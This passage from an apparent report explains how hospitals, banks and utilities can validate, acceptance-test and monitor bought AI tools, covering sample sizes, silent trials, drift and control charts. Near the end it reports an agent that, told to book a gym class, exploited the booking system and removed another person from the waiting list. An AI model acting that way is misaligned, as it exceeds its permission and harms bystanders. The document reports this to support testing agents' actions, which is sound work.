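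Still, a vendor usually cannot know these things before the sale, and afterwards it needs the hospital's help to learn them. At Mass General Brigham, the health system's own staff had to match the model's inputs to the names and codes in their records. A vendor that sells a separate tool and has no access to those records sees far less.

The conclusion still holds, but it does not settle who should do the measuring, because a test can be locally valid without being independent, and vice versa. If Epic tested the model on the 60-bed hospital's own patients, for example, the result would be local but still first-party evidence.

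### Chatbots that answer from an organisation's own documents

The same argument applies to generative systems, though there is less data. Many organisations want a chatbot that answers from their own documents, such as a hospital's treatment protocols or a bank's fee schedules. These chatbots generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *AI Assurance* (2026) explains that the two steps can fail separately. If the search finds last year's fee schedule, even an excellent model will write a clear but wrong answer.

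Leaderboards usually test only the model, so a buyer also needs a test that covers the system's document search. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built around company documents, scores whether an answer is broadly right, how many of the necessary facts it contains, how many of the right documents the search found and how many irrelevant ones it returned. Even the reference answers are open to correction, because checking every document in a large collection is not feasible.

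*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured how far public tests can mislead a buyer. It ranked language models on a public set of German questions, then again with internal datasets added. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.877, where 1 means the same order, but models still moved by 4.2 places on average, and about 41% moved by five or more. The higher-ranked models, which a buyer is most likely to consider, moved more than the others. The second ranking also included the public questions, so agreement with the internal material alone was probably lower. For summaries, the correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.914.

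Leaderboards still have some value. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) compares eight small models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with their performance at extracting information from clinical text. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.64, which means that both measures ranked about 23 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the same order. But MMLU was a poor guide to recall, the share of relevant items that a model finds. Recall matters more to the 60-bed hospital, whose main worry is what a summary leaves out.

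Another weakness of public tests is that their questions and answers, once online, can end up in the training data of later models. Those models may then score well without being any better at the task. *Thomson* (2026), which describes AI models for professional work such as law, gives this as a reason for building private tests. A hospital or bank can do the same on a small scale if it keeps the questions from the vendor. Such tests seem rare in healthcare research. Bielick and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models, only 5% of which used real patient data.

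### Objections to local validation

Local validation takes money and expertise, and the hospitals that have the least of both often serve the most vulnerable patients. Bielick and colleagues accept this, and want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local testing and governments to pay for shared infrastructure. They also question whether an organisation that cannot evaluate a system should use it at all. That last suggestion seems too strict as a general rule, because refusing a tool that is clearly better than what a small hospital does now also harms patients. It makes more sense to scale the effort to the risk, as the American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) recommends.

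Small sites also have too few cases to validate a system quickly. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome, which would take a hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year two and a half to five years to collect. Training a model on local data is hard for the same reason. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, two of three sites in a hospital network had too few patients to meet the guidelines for training one. Pooling cases with similar hospitals helps. A small test can also still expose a serious failure, such as a tool with a claimed sensitivity of 80% catching only 10 of 40 cases.

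Approval by a regulator does not show that a system works at a particular site. Even a thorough review before sale could not establish that Michigan's threshold should be 14 when Emory's was 37. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies and reported inconsistencies between approval and performance in real use. Bielick and colleagues cite a finding that 57% of approved AI devices had no clinical validation.

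Good results from many sites are a more serious alternative to local testing. Van Calster and colleagues point out that even tens of successful validations don't guarantee that a model will work at the next location, but local tests don't guarantee it either. Results from many sites are most useful for showing how much performance varies. A model for predicting deaths from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had an average AUROC of 0.77, but its AUROC at a new site could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. A range this wide gives a buyer good reason to test locally. If the range is narrow and the buyer's site resembles those in the studies, a brief check may be enough.

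Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the group its developers used, and researchers often treat one or two such tests as final proof. Youssef and colleagues object that these tests tend to take place where data are available rather than where hospitals will use the model. They write that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it without using its predictions in care, adjust it if necessary, and repeat the tests over time because patients and practices change.

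*From bedside to bench* argues that external validation is essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, though it agrees that no tool is ever fully validated. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, because a hospital that tests a tool someone else built is carrying out an external validation. They differ mainly on whether anyone also needs results from other sites. Buyers need them because they have to choose between products before they can try them all, and because without them every hospital would have to discover the same defect for itself.

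*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sensibly matches validation to where the tool will run and what happens if it is wrong. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards can first test it on data from its own past and recent patients, then run a silent trial if the predictions will influence care. A vendor that wants to sell the same model across the country also needs results from other institutions.

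## Tests a deployer can run before use

A local test starts with deciding what the tool is for, which errors the organisation cannot tolerate and what counts as a correct answer. Staff can make these decisions without knowing machine learning, and they already know things an outside engineer would have to ask about. For example, a ward doctor knows that a summary must mention a severe penicillin allergy, and a bank's complaints team knows which wrong answers about fees cost customers money.

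A 2025 pilot in Singapore supports this view. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each organisation first defined the risks that mattered most to it, and these risks were very specific. Fourtitude, which has a customer-service chatbot for utilities and public bodies in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. Changi General Hospital worried about factual errors in summaries of medical reports and wrong follow-up recommendations for patients.

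Scoring also depends on staff knowledge of which errors matter most. A standard score for summaries may weight every claim in the source equally, but the AI Verify Foundation points out that a wrong polyp count in the summary of a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary worthless.

Someone who recognises a correct answer may still be unable to build a test for it. One common score measures whether an answer is "faithful" to the source documents. Depending on the set-up, it counts either the statements that the documents support or those that they do not contradict. If a chatbot tells a customer that transfers to Norway are free, and the fee schedule does not mention Norway, the answer passes only under the second definition. Bank staff would reject the answer at once, but they might not notice that their test counts it as faithful.

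Test data are another obstacle. Finding or generating suitable data was a challenge in 13 of the 17 pilot projects, even with a specialist's help. The pilot's rules required an outside firm to do the testing, so the pilot is no evidence that deployers can do it alone.

Staff judgement has weaknesses. Experts disagree, as the two clinicians in the study by Lin and colleagues did, and people tend to test for failures they have already seen. The department that wants the tool also has a reason to set a low pass mark. The deployer is still the best judge of what a test should measure, but it may need help checking that the test measures it.

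### An acceptance procedure

An acceptance test is the set of checks a tool must pass before the organisation uses it. The procedure below draws mainly on IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide, and adds steps from healthcare practice that also suit predictive tools.

1. **Write down the intended use and the stop conditions.** One page is enough to say who will use the tool, on which cases and for which decision. Stop conditions are results that would make the organisation reject the tool or switch it off. IMDA recommends setting pass marks before the test, so that nobody can move them after seeing the results. Some are hard gates, where even one failure is unacceptable. Others are comparative, such as doing at least as well as staff do now.
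2. **Choose a few risks.** IMDA's list has five: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and vulnerability to prompts written to trick the system. Few tools need thorough tests for all five.
3. **Obtain the vendor's evidence and check it against the intended use.** The organisation needs to know which version the vendor tested, on whose cases and how it scored them. Any mismatch with the intended use belongs in the local test.
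4. **Build a local test set with staff labels.** Staff pick real past cases, both ordinary and difficult, and write down the right answer before they see the tool's output. At least some cases need two people working separately, to show how far they agree.
5. **Run the tool.** Singapore AISI advises testers to reach the system the way users will, with the same filters and connected software, but isolated from live systems. A generative tool can give different answers to the same question. If repeating the whole test costs too much, IMDA suggests running it once and repeating a smaller part, such as the borderline cases.
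6. **Compare the result with current practice.** An omission in one summary out of ten may be better or worse than what a doctor with ten minutes achieves.
7. **Check subgroups.** Staff break the results down by, for example, age, sex or language. A group with 12 cases can only give a hint, so a gap there is a reason to collect more. Staff can also change a single detail, such as the patient's sex, and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.
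8. **Run a silent trial.** The tool runs on live cases with its output hidden.
9. **Record the decision.** The record names the version, the cases, the results, the person who decided and any conditions. If someone changed a pass mark after the test, it gives the reason.

### How many cases a test needs

If the tool fails in a share p of all cases, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, testers treat any failure rate that makes this chance less than 5% as ruled out. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a cutoff of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

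| Cases, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a tool passes all 300 test cases, the deployer can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A single failure raises that bound to about 1.6%. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, though it stresses that there is no magic number. Tests of this size are good at finding common faults, but they cannot show that a rare fault is absent. If a tool fails in one case out of five, even 20 cases have about a 99% chance of exposing the fault.

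The published guidance contains an error on this point. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI put the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence at roughly 10,000. IMDA repeated the figure in a footnote to the Starter Kit. To see at least one failure with confidence C, a tester needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

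cases. With C = 0.9999 and p = 0.0001, that is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63%. The figure of 10,000 may come from dividing 1 by p, which gives the number of prompts that produce one failure on average. Mohiuddin's own conclusion, that testing by sheer volume is impractical, becomes stronger with the correct number.

A small organisation can review far fewer records if it chooses them deliberately. Suppose the hospital fears that summaries will leave out blood thinners, which one patient in 50 takes. A random sample of 300 records would include about six such patients. If the hospital instead picks 100 patients on blood thinners and finds no omissions, it can rule out an omission rate above 3% among them. Because only 2% of patients take blood thinners, that is equivalent to 0.06% of all summaries. A random sample would need about 5,000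 records to give the same assurance.

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, that they represent the group in question and that someone recognises every failure. Running the same 100 questions three times does not give 300 independent cases. Questions that staff invent may be easier or odder than those customers ask.

### Silent trials

A test on past records can miss problems that appear only when the tool receives live data. For example, *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. On live patients, the model's area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The researchers traced the problem to differences in the infants' ages and in which kidney was blocked, and to a change in the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the model reached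 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

A deployer that had bought this model could have found the failure the same way but would probably have needed the vendor to fix it. This is a single, dramatic case. The silent trials of sepsis tools in Boston had less dramatic results, but they showed how much a score depends on the definition of sepsis and the method of counting.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found no formal guidelines for such trials in healthcare. According to a summary by the company OwnYourAI, published under the same title, the review included 75 of 891 articles. Most reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but many overlooked how people would work with the tool. An international project, CANAIRI, is writing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines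 for safer AI use in medicine*.

Until that guidance appears, deployers can use the list of measures in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which includes missing data, delays, calibration, results by subgroup and how often the tool is used on patients it was not built for. A deployer can measure several of these without confirmed diagnoses. In three months, a hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year would see about ten, too few to estimate the tool's sensitivity, but it could count the alerts per shift and the patients for whom the tool had no data. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome linked to the one that matters, which also shortens the wait for results.

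A silent trial cannot show what staff will do with the output. They may ignore correct warnings or accept wrong ones, and *TRIAGE* recommends a separate live study to measure this. The hospital also has to decide beforehand whether anyone will look at the hidden output while the patients are still on the ward. If someone looks and acts on a warning, the trial is no longer silent for that patient, but if nobody looks, the tool may flag a danger that staff have missed and nobody will see the warning in time.

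### Three worked cases

The table applies the procedure to three purchases. The numbers are examples, and each organisation would set its own.

| | Hospital: record summariser | Bank: customer chatbot | Utility: demand forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Prepares a doctor to see a new patient | Answers questions about fees and cards | Predicts the next day's demand, hour by hour |
| Outside that use | Prescribing; discharge letters | Investment advice; promises of refunds | Any control of equipment |
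| Hard gate | A missing severe allergy | Another customer's data in an answer | A large shortfall on a peak evening |
| Test cases | 50 random records and 50 chosen ones | 200 questions from call-centre logs | Two past years |
| Right answer | Two clinicians' lists of needed facts | Product staff's answer, with its source | Metered demand |
| Comparison | A doctor's ten-minute summary | Call-centre staff | The present forecast |
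| Silent trial | Hidden summaries for a month of admissions | Hidden drafts beside staff's replies | Hidden forecasts through a winter |

Vendor evidence for a summariser should include the length of the longest record it can handle, because the tool tested in San Diego often reached its limit. The hospital's 50 chosen records therefore include the longest ones, along with those of patients who have allergies or take blood thinners. If two clinicians each spend 20 minutes on each of the 100 records, labelling takes about 67 hours. That is a lot of staff time for a 60-bed hospital, though many projects in the Singapore pilot needed 50 to 100 hours from the deployer and tester combined.

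The clinicians then calculate precision, the share of statements in the summary that are correct, and completeness, the share of needed facts that the summary contains. IMDA warns that a summary copied word for word from the source would score perfectly on both, so the hospital should also measure length.

Suppose the tool leaves out a needed fact in 10 of the 50 random records, and doctors given ten minutes to summarise each of the same records leave one out in 12 of them. The hospital can't conclude that the tool is better, because with so few records the tool's true omission rate could still be about 12 percentage points higher than the doctors'. If that is too much to accept, the hospital can test more records or restrict the tool to patients for whom an omission would do less harm.

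If the tool also gives recommendations, the hospital should test the steps that lead to them. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve first compared the final output with an expert's answer. It then checked the extracted facts separately and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should have followed. These extra checks used simple scripts and help show whether a wrong recommendation comes from a misread report or a misapplied guideline.

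The bank's product staff can tell whether a wrong answer comes from the document search or the model if they note the correct document for each question and the vendor shows which passages the chatbot retrieved. IMDA recommends checking the search even when the answers look right, since the chatbot can give a correct answer after a faulty search.

The test set also needs questions that the chatbot should decline, including some plainly outside its task, such as a request for share tips, and some that sound ordinary but have no answer in the documents. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, produces the second kind by making questions from an organisation's documents and then removing the information needed to answer them. The test should also check for wrongful refusals. At Changi Airport, testers counted how many of the requests that the chatbot refused were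 ones it should have answered.

A pass mark given as a percentage can look stricter than it is. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government chatbots, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers, so a chatbot could pass with 80 unsafe ones. IMDA defends this as realistic because most users are harmless and no application resists every attack, but it adds that even one answer that could mislead citizens requires investigation. A bank should likewise investigate any answer that misstates a fee, since an error rate of 1% on 10,000 questions a month would misinform 100 customers.

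The bank has to rerun the test if anyone edits the prompt before launch. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, expanded the prompt of Llama 3 8B, a small, older model, with general rules for good answers. The model had followed its instructions on 14 of 15 document questions (93.3%), and with the new prompt it did so on 12 (80%). A difference that small could easily be chance, but it is still a good reason to read the failed answers before launch.

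A silent trial works less well for a chatbot than for a summariser. After the first reply, the customer responds to what the employee wrote, so the trial doesn't show how the chatbot would handle a customer's reaction to its own answers. The bank can judge single replies this way, but to test whole conversations it needs staff to play customers, followed by a small live trial in which customers can easily reach a person.

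**The utility.** A demand forecast is the easiest of the three to test because the company already has records of actual demand. In an offline replay, the company feeds the tool past data in the order they arrived and asks for a forecast at each point. The main danger is giving the tool information that nobody had at the time. For example, it must receive the weather forecast for the next day, not the actual weather. The replay should also cover only periods that the vendor did not use to train the model, since the tool may otherwise reproduce its training data.

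The company then compares the tool's errors with those of its current forecast and of a simple rule, such as using demand at the same hour a week earlier. The average error can mislead, because a tool may be very accurate on ordinary days and wrong by 10% on the coldest evening, when a shortage would do most harm. Two years of data contain about 17,500 hours but perhaps ten very cold evenings, and because errors in neighbouring hours tend to occur together, the company has only about ten separate cases for judging how the tool performs on such evenings.

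A fault-detection tool's hit rate is hard to measure because failures are rare. Suppose a company with 5,000 transformers has records of 12 failures over ten years, and in a replay of those records the tool flags nine of them in advance. The measured hit rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 91%. False alarms are much easier to measure. If the tool flags 2% of the transformers each year, engineers must do 100 inspections a year, or about 110 for every failure it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an inspection and a failure cost, which the company knows better than any vendor.

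A replay cannot show how the grid would have behaved if operators had acted on the tool's output, so the company should keep the tool advisory at first. The control room sees the forecast or warning, and an engineer decides what to do. The tool should have no technical connection that lets it operate equipment, which is safer than having one and relying on an instruction not to use it. The company should also record when engineers overrule the tool and whether they were right to. If they never overrule it, they may have stopped checking its output, which would give the tool more influence than intended.

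### Tools made for non-specialists

The Starter Kit is probably the most complete free guide for a deployer that wants to test a generative application itself. Version 1.0 appeared in January 2026, after more than 60 companies commented in a public consultation. A hospital manager could follow its first step, on choosing risks and pass marks. The later chapters are harder because IMDA wrote the kit for developers, testers and compliance staff, and readers need to be able to choose between technical measures of text similarity. Several of the recommended benchmarks were still in development at publication, and most of those cover Singapore and its neighbours.

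IMDA is gradually adding the tests to Moonshot, a free testing program. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that the user connects the application, picks a test and the number of prompts, and receives a grade from A to E. This takes no programming, but the user needs an access key for the application and, for some tests, another for the language model that grades the answers. A summariser inside a health record system may not offer such access. The program's documentation has also lagged behind the guide. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists four risks and omits biased decisions, which the guide's 2026 version covers. Even with an A for data leakage, the 60-bed hospital would not know whether summaries omit allergies.

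IMDA launched a second kit, for testing agents, on 14 October 2026. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that begins with identifying risks and designing tests. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers which tools and information an agent used, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. Chee also describes an agent in Australia that was told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the booking was completed would have missed this. A hospital whose summariser starts to order scans would need the same kind of check on its actions.

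Health organisations also have many governance guides. The American Heart Association's advisory, for example, divides the work into phases before, during and after a tool's introduction. Such guides help a hospital decide who approves a tool and when, but they are less useful for building a test set.

There is little evidence that any of these tools lead to better decisions. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the pilot's test results, so we cannot tell from their report how many serious faults the tests found. The Starter Kit includes some encouraging examples. Tests of GPT-Legal, which summarises Singapore court judgments, led its developers to highlight passages with weak support in the source. But IMDA helped to build GPT-Legal and chose the examples. Developers also have more control over a product than a hospital that buys it.

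No published study seems to have compared organisations that used such a guide with similar ones that did not. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by planting known faults in a summariser, giving it to 20 small hospitals, half of them with the guide, and counting the faults each group finds.

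## Checks after the system is in use

A test before use covers one version of a tool, one set of cases and staff who are still new to it. All of these change. Drift is a change in performance over time caused by changes in the cases, the data or the system. It can happen even if nobody changes the software.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, although their models and alert thresholds stayed the same. The sepsis system's AUROC was 0.80 before use, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope, which is ideally 1, fell sooner, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69. A slope below 1 means that high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have seen almost no change in the first six months.

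### Four causes of drift

The cases a system handles can change after it is in use. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) applied their monitoring method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, and the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version of the calculator that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated. Scientific American reports that an algorithm at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, also performed worse during the pandemic. Clinical practice changed in the same period, so new kinds of patients may not fully explain these problems.

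A change in how equipment or staff record the data can do as much damage. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British screening programme where an AI tool set to the vendor's threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration cut this to 13.0%. Then a software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the rate, and the programme needed a new threshold. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the loss of calibration correlated much more closely with missing and late data than with changes in the patients' demographics.

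A vendor's update can make a tool better on average and worse for some people. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The new version gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, up from 642, but 11 cancers lost their top score. It also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled without finding cancer, up from 25.2%.

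The company that runs a foundation model can also change the model's behaviour by accident. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic, describes three faults in the servers that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and users' complaints helped the company find it. A hospital whose vendor relied on that model would have received no notice of a change, because Anthropic did not know it had degraded the service.

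Changes in staff behaviour are harder to document. Feng and colleagues cite research on TREWS, a sepsis warning system, which found that clinicians' readiness to respond to alerts depended on their earlier experience with the system. The obvious danger is that staff will rely on a tool too much. If doctors stop opening the notes because the last 200 summaries were fine, more omissions will affect patients even if the tool omits no more than before.

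### What a deployer can monitor without specialists

Most of the useful signals are counts that an organisation already has or can easily collect. The table draws partly on *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which suggests weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents and software updates.

| Signal | What a change may mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts, summaries or answers | Different cases, or a broken data feed | Can stay level while quality falls |
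| Missing or late inputs | Staff or equipment record data differently | Does not show whether anyone came to harm |
| Overrides and edits by staff | More overrides: worse output or less trust. Fewer: better output or over-reliance | Ambiguous without a look at the cases |
| Complaints, IT tickets and near misses | Failures that nobody expected | Staff report only some of them |
| Random outputs that staff review | Errors that users overlooked | Takes staff time |
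| Fixed test set, rerun after updates | The system has changed | Does not reveal a change in the cases |

The random sample should include cases where the tool found nothing. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has passed as normal, since nobody else would look at them. Small samples reveal common errors quickly, but rare ones take longer to find. If staff review 20 summaries in a month and find no omissions, they can rule out only omission rates above about 14%. If they find none in 240 summaries over a year, they can rule out rates above about 1.2%, provided the rate stayed the same throughout.

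Staff also have to be willing to do these checks. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) notes that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work. Setting aside a fixed hour each month for checks may get more cooperation than adding a verification button to every case.

The 100 records from the 60-bed hospital's acceptance test can serve as its fixed test set. After each update, staff should compare individual results as well as the total score. If 20 summaries failed before an update and 18 fail after it, the tool may have fixed ten failures and introduced eight new ones. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome from the old one. If a bank reruns 200 questions and the chatbot now refuses or passes on 12 that it used to answer, the share is 6%, and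 staff read those 12. The measure doesn't count cases where the chatbot still answers but now gives the wrong fee, so staff need to check correctness as well.

Some changes in test results are random. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave several Claude models 25 programming prompts three to five times each, and the responses to some prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another. A deployer should therefore run the old version at least twice to learn how much its results vary. Chishti and colleagues also recommend a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, since a better average can hide a new failure in something the organisation depends on.

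A fixed test set also becomes outdated. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) advises hospitals to pair it with clinicians' review of new cases. If a language model does the grading, that model may have changed too. Having it rescore cases that clinicians have already graded helps to detect such changes.

### What the contract has to allow

A deployer can do much of this only if the vendor cooperates, so the terms belong in the contract before anyone signs it:

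- **Notice of changes.** The vendor announces each new model, prompt, threshold or data source in advance, with a version number, and reports faults as soon as it learns of them.
- **Time to test.** The deployer can run its test set on the new version while the old one remains in use.
- **Logs.** The deployer can export inputs, outputs, versions and times in a form its staff can read.
- **The right to roll back.** The deployer can return to the previous version, or switch the tool off without penalty, if the new one fails.

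The vendor may not be able to promise all of this. Chishti and colleagues point out that companies hosting language models rarely disclose changes in detail, so a vendor may learn of a change no sooner than its customers. The vendor can get similar terms from its own supplier, or run a short test every day and pass on the results. According to *AI Assurance*, providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so the right to roll back is temporary, but it gives the hospital time to find a replacement.

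*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that organisations suspend an agent whenever the provider releases a new version of the underlying model, until the agent passes its tests again. This is sensible for an agent that orders treatment or moves money, but only if staff can still do the work without it. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses, under which a licence lasts only a short time and the system must pass validation again before renewal. These clauses suit systems that a deployer cannot monitor properly. The paper also calls for a plan to remove the system safely if it fails or the vendor goes out of business.

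### A control chart for a warning tool

A control chart helps staff decide whether a monthly figure has moved further than chance would explain. Suppose a tool raises 100 alerts a month, and 40% of them are normally correct. The standard error of the monthly share is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The usual rule is to investigate any result more than three standard errors from normal. Here the lower limit is 40 − 14.7, or about 25%. If the true share of correct alerts falls to 30%, the tool has lost a quarter of its correct alerts, but the chance of 25 or fewer correct alerts in a month is only 16%. The hospital would wait six months on average for the first signal, with a one in three chance of seeing none in half a year.

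Each month's result is weak evidence, but several poor months in a row are strong evidence. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds them up. The hospital takes the midpoint between 40 and 30 as its reference, and each month adds the shortfall from 35 to a running total that never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 35 − xₜ)

where xₜ is the number of correct alerts in month t. It investigates when the total reaches 13.

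| Month | Correct alerts out of 100 | Below the 25% limit? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 42 | No | 0 |
| February | 37 | No | 0 |
| March (true share falls to 30%) | 31 | No | 4 |
| April | 27 | No | 12 |
| May | 33 | No | 14: investigate |

This rule cuts the average wait for a signal from six months to a little over three, and raises the chance of a signal within six months from about 66% to about 95%. It does not make false alarms more common. If the true share stays at 40%, either method produces a false alarm at most about once every 70 years.

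That is far more caution than most hospitals need. With a limit of two standard errors, a fall to 30% would cross the limit in 55% of months, and there would be a false alarm about every three years. If each false alarm takes an afternoon of reading records, this seems worthwhile for one chart, though ten such charts would produce a false alarm every four months.

Small hospitals gain most from adding up the evidence across months. With 20 alerts a month, the three-standard-error limit is 7%. If the share fell to 30%, the monthly figure would drop below that limit in fewer than one month in 100. These calculations assume that the hospital knows the normal share. If it estimated the 40% from a single month of 100 alerts, the true figure could easily be 35%. Feng and colleagues designed a more complex CUSUM method that allows for this uncertainty, but a hospital would need a statistician to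 set it up.

### When a correct warning looks false

The chart relies on a record of which alerts were correct, but this can be impossible to determine when staff prevent the predicted illness. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would develop septic shock without extra treatment, and staff act on the alerts and prevent it in 15 of them. The records now show 25 correct alerts instead of 40, so the chart signals a failure although the tool's accuracy has not changed. If staff later start to ignore the alerts, more patients will develop shock and the tool will appear to improve.

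The problem also arises outside sepsis care. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a tool that predicts readmissions. Patients with high scores get more follow-up care, which may keep them out of hospital. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

Successful treatment could also explain part of Kopanitsa's results. Calibration fell furthest in the two systems that sent staff an alert or a list of patients to review, and treating those patients successfully would make the systems' predictions look too high. Changes in the data are also a plausible cause, and the study cannot separate the two.

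One remedy is to look only at patients who received no extra treatment. This group contains few high-risk patients, because staff tend to treat them, so the overall error rate or AUROC for the group is misleading. Feng and colleagues instead compare patients with the same predicted risk and check whether their outcomes have changed over time. This works if, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment.

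This check can also work if doctors pick out the sicker patients to treat, as long as the bias this creates stays constant. For example, if untreated patients with a score of 40% always do ten percentage points better than the whole group would have done without treatment, a change in their outcomes still indicates a change in the tool's calibration. But the bias may change once doctors trust the tool more. Over-trust also slows detection, because if staff treat everyone the tool flags, no untreated high-risk patients are left to compare.

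Clinicians could instead review a sample of alerts and judge whether each was reasonable given the information available at the time. This suits small organisations, but it takes time, and reviewers who know what happened to the patient may judge differently. Hiding a random share of alerts would give the clearest evidence, but it could harm patients whose warnings nobody sees. A bank can run a similar test with less risk of harm by letting a few small flagged payments through and refunding any fraud.

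Checks for missing inputs and late data do not require anyone to know the outcome. They can be done immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses for Kopanitsa's diagnostic system took two to eight weeks. These checks can show that something has changed, but staff still have to find out whether it matters.

### What hospitals and banks do

Most American hospitals with predictive AI say they evaluate their models after introducing them, but interviews suggest that these evaluations can be minimal. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) reports that most institutions used ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled monitoring nothing about five years earlier, then deciding to check at least once a year. Vendors often provide no monitoring plan either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should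 Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Stanford Health Care has one of the more developed monitoring programmes. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes plans that cover whether a system runs properly, is still accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians. Each plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. Specifying who must act and how is easy to copy and probably matters most, since monitoring is useless if nobody is responsible for responding to the results.

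The spending is harder for other organisations to match. IHI, a healthcare improvement non-profit, describes hospitals that assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional, but says most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist and a co-author of its framework, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. The 60-bed hospital could start by having one clinician and one IT employee track two or three of the signals in the table.

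There is less evidence on banks. Banks are used to monitoring models, but most UK financial firms rely mainly on vendors' assurances for AI they buy, so banks may not always monitor other companies' products.

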